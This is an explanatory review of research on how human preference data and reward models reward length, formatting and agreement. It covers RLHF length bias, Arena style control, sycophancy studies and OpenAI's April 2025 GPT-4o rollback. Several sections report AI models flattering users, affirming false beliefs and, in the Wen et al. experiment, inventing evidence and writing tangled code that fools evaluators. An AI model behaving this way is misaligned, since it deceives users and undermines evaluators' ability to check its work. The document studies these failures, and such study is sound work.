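Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF makes responses longer, and mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF was due to length. They trained a small language model with RLHF on three datasets, WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They then grouped the outputs by length and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. If training had taught the model to write better answers, rewards should have risen even among answers of similar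 length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, with the highest scores for answers close to a fixed target length. An AI system, used in place of human judges, compared the resulting answers with the model's answers before RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at similar lengths | 2% | 53% | 27% |
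| Win rate after normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may have favoured long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, they had the original model write eight answers for each question and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the model trained on length, yet won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer. Rewarding length may therefore have improved the content as well.

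They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they balanced the training data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. A data-augmentation method cut the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

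Length still strongly predicts ratings in more recent analyses. Chen and colleagues compared responses in the PRISM data, holding the prompt, the model and the response's position fixed. A response longer by one standard deviation received 5.56 more rating points, while lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The survey of participants' priorities had not included length. The association between length and ratings was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics.

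### LMArena's style control

A leaderboard has a similar problem to a reward model. LMArena, which has since shortened its name to Arena, uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn visitors' votes into a score for each AI model. A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers may rank above one that is more often right. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds style to the regression:

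log-odds of A winning = (score of model A − score of model B) + γ₁ × (length difference) + γ₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The regression has four style terms: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each term is the relative difference between the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B), which is then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the style coefficients and the models' scores together, so the scores describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

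| Coefficient | All four style terms | Formatting terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit of extra length would raise a model's chance of winning against an otherwise equal model from 50% to about 56%. In the second column, which leaves length out of the regression, lists appear more than three times as valuable, because answers with lists tend to be longer and the regression attributes some of length's effect to lists.

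The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, with tone graded on five levels from very negative to very positive.

### When an adjustment removes something raters value

LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and that length might correlate with quality. For example, explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives the same warning about positive tone.

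For example, suppose voters care only about thoroughness, and model A's answers are typically one unit longer than model B's because they are more thorough. A wins 62% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.5. Within each model's answers, an extra unit of length also comes with enough added thoroughness to raise the log-odds of winning by 0.5. The regression has no term for thoroughness, so it attributes the 0.5 to length, and A and B are tied after the adjustment.

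Now suppose that the extra length is padding and that long answers impress voters. The votes and the adjusted tie could be exactly the same. Here the adjustment has removed a bias, but in the first case it took away credit that A had earned. Choosing between these interpretations requires information from outside the votes.

In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters in one newer type of comparison favoured whichever model appeared on the left. The site added a term to correct for this. The adjustment shouldn't remove anything voters want, since nobody has a reason to value an answer for being on the left. The site also corrected for an advantage held by models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. It is less clear whether this correction removes something voters want, since users might reasonably value a consistent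 manner.

An independent measure of quality can also help. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared people's choices between answers to clinical questions with ratings of each answer's safety-critical qualities. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to have lower safety-critical ratings. In that setting, someone choosing an answer for its safety would have good reason to discount length.

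Formatting preferences are often a matter of taste, not mistakes that an analyst should correct. The study of personalisation found that adding a table to a response raises its chance of winning to 54% for a typical user, although 42% of users prefer the version without one. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, even though annotators overall strongly prefer lists. Analysts should adjust for formatting when ranking by substance, but not when predicting which assistant people will enjoy using.

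A style adjustment that suits one task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when answers were based on web searches, and returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

Changing the length of responses directly may not settle how much it affects ratings, because it is hard to change nothing else. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare AI-written legal work of different intended quality. The lawyers chose the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and that version was usually longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage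 points. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues don't conclude that the lawyers were biased, because good legal work often considers unusual cases, which takes space.

### Rewriting a response twice

Rewriting is easier to repeat at scale if a reward model is the judge. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses rewriting to measure how a single attribute affects a reward model's score. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute would mix its effect with the effects of anything that accompanies it, such as typing errors in negative reviews.

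Asking a language model to rewrite each response, changing only the attribute, is an improvement, but language models tend to tidy up other things as they go. Reber and colleagues therefore ask the model to rewrite the text a second time, to restore the original attribute. They discard the original's score and compare the two rewrites:

effect = score of the rewrite with the attribute − score of the rewrite without it

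The two rewrites have both been through the rewriter, so its usual side effects should cancel out when they are compared. One test used film reviews and looked at whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that did start with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6, but it had also corrected the spelling. The second restored "It was great", kept the corrections and again scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

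Across the whole set of reviews, the plain comparison and the single-rewrite method became less accurate as the researchers added more errors, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and made the longer reviews in the sample increasingly positive. RATE's estimate of the effect of length on the classifier's score stayed near zero, but the plain comparison's estimate grew.

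The researchers prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change. For example, it must correct spelling as often when making a text more positive as when making it more negative. The second is that those side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. For instance, a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer, and may not remove the same facts when it shortens the answer again.

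On several leading reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. An answer about solid-state drives shows how this can happen. The original, a roughly formatted list, scored 0.134. A longer rewrite scored 0.174, and shortening that rewrite lowered the score only to 0.163. Length appears to add 0.040 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only about 0.01 when it is compared with the shorter rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from faulty measurement.

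That doesn't necessarily contradict Singhal and colleagues, who studied different reward models and measured how rewards changed as training made answers longer. Training can also add things that tend to accompany length, including useful detail, whereas RATE is meant to hold everything else constant.

The method also requires someone to judge whether the rewrites are faithful, and some attributes don't apply to every text. When the researchers asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewriter produced one about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". RATE estimates the preferences of a reward model, which may differ from those of the people whose choices trained it. To measure those people's preferences over components, researchers would have to show them the two rewrites and ask which they prefer.

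## Whether preference data rewards flattery or the correct content it comes with

When a reply is both agreeable and correct, raters may choose it for either reason, and removing the agreement usually makes the reply incorrect. Suppose a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The user is right, so a good reply agrees. If the user had said that water boils at a higher temperature, a reply that agreed would be sycophantic.

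The usual explanation for sycophancy in AI assistants is that raters prefer responses that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, that reward models learn this preference, and that training the assistant to score well amplifies it. This explanation became widely known after OpenAI rolled back a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. But some of these claims can be false while others are true. For example, even if raters like agreement only when it is correct, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general.

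### Agreement as a predictor of raters' choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the first premise on 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They coded each answer as +1 (response A), −1 (response B) or 0 (neither), then estimated the weights of all the features together with a Bayesian logistic regression. Before fitting it, they assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

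The 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A response that agreed more with the user but was otherwise equal would therefore be chosen at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen.

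GPT-4 had labelled agreement with stated beliefs separately from agreement with implied ones. The regression could not reliably separate their effects, so the researchers reported the combined effect. To see how much an unmeasured feature might matter, they left features out of the regression and re-estimated the weights. Agreement remained among the strongest predictors of choices each time, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better.

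This check cannot rule out the influence of unmeasured features, and GPT-4's truthfulness labels may contain mistakes. If the users in a dataset are usually right, the response that agrees with them is usually the correct one. When GPT-4 misses a factual error, the regression may then attribute to agreement a choice that the rater made based on accuracy. The effect is small enough that such mistakes could account for a meaningful part of it.

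### Persuasive agreement against corrections

A more direct test is to show people a false belief and ask them to choose between agreement and correction. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

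The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The two replies also differed in detail and polish, so this result alone doesn't show a strong preference for agreement. Corrections that included an explanation usually outscored the agreeing replies. The agreeing replies came close to matching them only on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 itself was most inclined to believe, where they scored higher in 45% of cases. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects how little the bare corrections offered.

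Five crowdworkers also compared each reply that agreed with a false belief with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. When they chose the agreeing reply, flattery is an unlikely reason, because the reply agreed with someone else's belief. They had no internet access and may have found the false argument convincing.

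### Agreement graded by whether the user was right

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in existing data. Their AI grader identified the claims in a user's message and labelled each one, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then placed each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In an initial check, its verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 items.

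The researchers graded 41,783 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to its website, now called Arena, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

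| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
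| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters do not favor agreement across all kinds of claim and all datasets, as they would if they had a general taste for it. Agreement with valid factual claims has a positive margin in all three datasets, as expected if raters want correct answers. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin is large in Chatbot Arena, small in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data contain some signal that could teach sycophancy, but that it depends on the claims, the users and the instructions to annotators.

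Individual cells warrant some caution. The researchers included any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points if half the pairs were ties. When they repeated the main analysis with two other AI graders, all the overall margins stayed positive, but the graders often disagreed about particular pairs.

The overall margins also understate the preference for agreement because they include ties, which provide no evidence about it and make up 70% of Community Alignment. The next table excludes ties from the published shares, including those for the mistakes of agreeing with a claim that needed correction and challenging a valid one.

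| How often this response wins, if only one of the pair fits the description | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Wrongly agrees | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Wrongly challenges | 41% | 26% | 39% |

If raters cared only about accuracy and could always recognise it, responses that wrongly challenge the user or wrongly agree with them would usually lose. Responses that wrongly challenge the user do usually lose, by almost three to one in Chatbot Arena. But responses that wrongly agree win slightly more often than they lose in two datasets, and win as often as they lose in the third.

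Either a taste for flattery or sincere error would explain this asymmetry. Someone who types a false claim into Chatbot Arena probably believes it, and will see a reply that agrees as correct. That voter could care only about accuracy and still reward unwarranted agreement. The grader's mistakes add further uncertainty, because mislabelling a valid claim as invalid would make warranted agreement look unwarranted.

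### Agreement in personal advice

Personal advice often has no factual answer to check, so raters have less to weigh against the pleasure of hearing that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophantic advice in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves as the narrator in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version.

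Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to return to it. After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic AI considered themselves more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and also reports that people trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

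Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence for the first premise than any regression on existing data. But Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so participants may have been reacting partly to a conversation that was more about themselves. The live study also focused on fairly minor and ambiguous disputes, where it is harder to say how much agreement was unwarranted.

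Cheng's group has also looked for social sycophancy, or replies that protect the user's self-image, in four preference datasets. It was significantly more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small. ELEPHANT, the benchmark from Cheng's group for this behaviour, checks whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that this counts warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers wrote cold replies to minimise all three scores. These replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the rival benchmark's test for a suitable amount of validation. A preference for replies that score high on ELEPHANT could therefore partly reflect a preference for kindness, which an assistant can show while telling users they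 are wrong.

### How correct agreement can teach sycophancy

A reward model may learn to favor flattery even if the raters whose choices it was trained on do not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims can rightly reward agreement with them and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

A hypothetical rater gives correctness a weight of 2 and agreement a weight of 0. In every pair, one reply agrees with the user's claim and the other disputes it, and the user is right 90% of the time. The rater picks the correct reply 88.1% of the time, so the agreeing reply wins 0.9 × 88.1% + 0.1 × 11.9% = 80.5% of comparisons.

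If the reward model can detect agreement but not factual accuracy, its best fit gives agreement a weight of 1.42, the log-odds of 80.5%. When a user says something false, it will score the sycophantic reply 1.42 points above the correction, although the rater would have chosen the correction 88.1% of the time. If users were right in 70% of pairs, the learned weight would be 0.63, and at 50% it would be zero.

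A reward model that could check facts perfectly would avoid the mistake, given enough data. In the tenth of pairs where the user was wrong, correctness and agreement would favor different responses, so the model would learn a weight of 2 for correctness and 0 for agreement. Real reward models can check only some facts, so they are likely to rely on agreement most where the facts are hardest to verify. Simulations by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar fit this account. Their reward models were less accurate on pairs where truthfulness conflicted with following instructions if the two had usually gone together in training.

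The first premise can therefore be false while the second is partly true. A developer could collect careful labels from raters who never reward flattery and still train a reward model that does. The remedy would be to add more examples of users who are wrong, because the raters' preferences would need no correction.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

Rewarding agreement does not always make an assistant more sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which the third premise holds. The usual RLHF objective includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

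For a prompt containing a false claim, suppose each response either agrees with the claim or corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when

average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing responses > average of e^(β × reward) over correcting responses

Each average gives more weight to responses that the original model produces more often. If β is small, the condition is approximately that agreeing responses have the higher average reward. As β grows, the few responses with the highest rewards matter more.

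For example, suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time. All its corrections receive a reward of 1. Of the replies that agree, 90% are clumsy and receive 0, while 10% are highly persuasive and receive 4. The average reward is 0.4 for agreement and 1 for correction, so a developer who compared averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

| Strength of training (β) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
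|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that agree with the false claim | 30% | 28.9% | 29.9% | 50.1% | 94.5% |

Gentle training reduces it slightly, but with stronger training the model finds the persuasive replies and produces them more and more often. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-reward response out of N, has a similar effect as N increases. Amplification is weak if the original model almost always gives the same kind of reply, because there is then little variation to select from.

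The researchers also trace the average rewards back to raters' choices. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreement earns the higher average reward exactly when its average log-odds of beating a correction are positive. For example, if agreement has a 55% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, and a 5% chance in the tenth because the agreeing reply is dangerous, its average log-odds are about −0.11. Correction then earns the higher average reward, even though raters lean towards agreement in 90% of the pairs.

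The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in the condition, divided by β, or zero if that number is negative. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.85, which brings agreement back from 50.1% to the original 30% but no lower. Shapira and colleagues prove that, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from rising. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims.

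To apply the minimal correction, a developer needs to know which claims are false and which replies endorse them. Penalizing all agreement would also penalize an assistant for confirming that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Training may also exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by teaching the assistant to endorse false claims in wording that the detector classifies as neutral. The researchers did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

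They tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question containing a user's mistaken suggestion, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they used best-of-N selection on a different model's replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

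Since corrections scored higher on most prompts, training could either raise or lower overall sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues saw both effects with the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-N sampling made a base assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model being trained became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on an argument to match the user's opinion of it.

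### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, assistants should show much less of it before that training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing versions of three openly documented models saved after each stage of training. The table compares each model after training on example answers with the same model after preference training.

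| Sycophancy before → after preference training | Abandons a correct answer when challenged | Sides with the user's opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model already had at least 92% of its later score before preference training. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. The four datasets that triggered this pattern most strongly were all collections of example answers.

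These models are small and learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the results may not carry over to assistants that developers optimize more strongly for a learned reward. An average change near zero could also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, which would be expected given the reward models' mixed scores. If other assistants wrote some of the example answers, preference training could still have contributed indirectly.

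The training stage at which sycophancy appears also depends on the test. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. They found that models trained only to continue text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. Yang and colleagues, however, found that such models abandoned correct answers more often than any later version. These models are not built for conversation, so their responses to objections may depend heavily on how researchers present the question and filter the replies.

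Preference data may also teach sycophancy even if it contains few examples of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew with the number of randomly chosen comparisons used in training, at about the same rate as general learning from the data. The researchers could discard over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the data and that simple filtering will not remove it. Auditors who check only for preferred responses that flatter could miss this source of sycophancy.

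### What would separate taste from accuracy

The evidence for a broad taste for flattery is strongest in personal advice, where randomly assigned sycophancy raised people's ratings. The effect in HH-RLHF also survived controls for truthfulness and about 21 other features, and raters largely did not penalise responses for wrongly agreeing with the user in any of the three datasets Meta examined. But the overall margins are modest, agreement often wins where it is warranted, and Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement. The localised reading fits existing preference data better, but it does not rule out a taste for flattery that appears mainly when people judge advice about themselves.

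A better-controlled experiment could keep the responses fixed and change only the user's stated view. Raters would compare the same two replies to a question of opinion, one supporting a policy and one opposing it, after a user who supports the policy, a user who opposes it and a user who gives no view. The replies' length, warmth and quality of argument would then be the same in all three cases. If the supporting reply wins 70%, 50% and 60% of the time respectively, agreeing with the user adds about 0.42 to a reply's log-odds of winning. If it wins 60% each time, the raters are indifferent to agreement.

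For factual claims, researchers would also need to know what raters believe. They could show raters true and false claims, each with equally warm and detailed replies that agree or disagree, and give half the raters a reliable answer key. If raters with the key don't prefer replies that agree with false claims, the other raters were making honest mistakes. If raters with the key still prefer those replies, they like agreement enough to overlook an error they can see.

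Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data reward sycophancy more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because that person is likely to share the prompt's misconceptions. The three datasets cannot settle this. Community Alignment's annotators also judged replies to their own prompts but showed little preference for agreement, and the datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would have both the prompt writers and strangers judge the same replies to the same prompts.

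Even a complete account of the raters would not show what a reward model learns from their labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels without training models on them. The missing experiment is to train several reward models on labels from the same raters, varying only the share of users who are wrong, and compare how highly the models score agreement with false claims. If those scores fell as the share of wrong users rose, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing which prompts they collect, without asking raters to judge differently.

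## Models trained on approval of whole responses: three documented cases

Developers rarely publish experiments in which they change one part of their preference data and retrain. But in three documented cases, researchers or developers traced how an unwanted component grew after training on bundled approval, which is approval of a whole response that also rewards components the rater did not want or did not notice. One case is a laboratory experiment. OpenAI described the other two after ChatGPT users had already encountered the results.

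### Answers that convince without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

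Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated approval. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's official tests. This simulated approval correlated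 with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

| Before → after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
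| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row shows the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

The researchers read the outputs and the evaluators' explanations to find what had changed. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for its answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program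 passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Those models did become more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems responsible for the errors.

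### A challenge to the experiment

The reward was more flawed than was clear from the paper. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that when they tried to extend the experiment, their trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never received the story, so they could score an answer only by how it sounded, and training had little to improve except persuasiveness.

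Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with the full text, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the missing-text problems and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for most of the gain, and something else, perhaps the newer model, prevented the decline.

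Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. That is a fair description of many evaluators, but the paper does not mention the missing text and presents its training as standard practice.

The replication covers only one of the three versions and involved no human evaluators. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than before. For programming, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which could itself encourage dense code, but they didn't retrain that model. The false-positive rates are still sound measurements of how these particular models affected evaluators. They support the claim that training favours persuasion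 when the source of approval cannot check correctness, but they don't show how often ordinary training meets that condition.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether responses are correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model aimed to please users, by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

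The company began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring usage and feedback had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the thumbs ratings as one of several possible causes, although *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic assistants mislead novices, summarises its explanation as roughly that the ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed that together they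 had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI published no ablation, a test in which developers retrain the model with one change removed to see whether the problem disappears.

Several changes that are harmless individually could be harmful together. Suppose that, before the update, adding flattery to a response lowered its total reward by 0.4. The thumbs signal raises the reward for flattery by 0.3, and another change, which dilutes the primary signal, raises it by another 0.3. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the total reward by 0.1, so training discourages it. With both, flattery raises the total by 0.2, so training encourages it. Removing either change would fix the problem, so neither is the sole cause. Testing every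 combination of just the three changes OpenAI named would require eight versions of the model.

OpenAI's tests before launch failed to reveal the problem for a related reason. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI measures these reactions through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, among other things. If flattery gets more thumbs-ups during training, it will tend to get more in the test too, so this kind of test is unlikely to reveal a fault that raises the scores it measures.

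OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Standard tests may miss this kind of change more generally. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness, but their scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

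OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one response at the time. Someone might enjoy each of an assistant's compliments and still trust it less after a month, and no single rating would record that. OpenAI has not published its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data or said how heavily it weighted those ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much users rewarded flattery and how much they rewarded the useful content that came with it.

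### Goblins and gremlins

The clearest evidence about a specific component comes from the goblins, gremlins and other creatures that OpenAI's models began to put into their metaphors with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, and a reward signal encouraged responses in that style.

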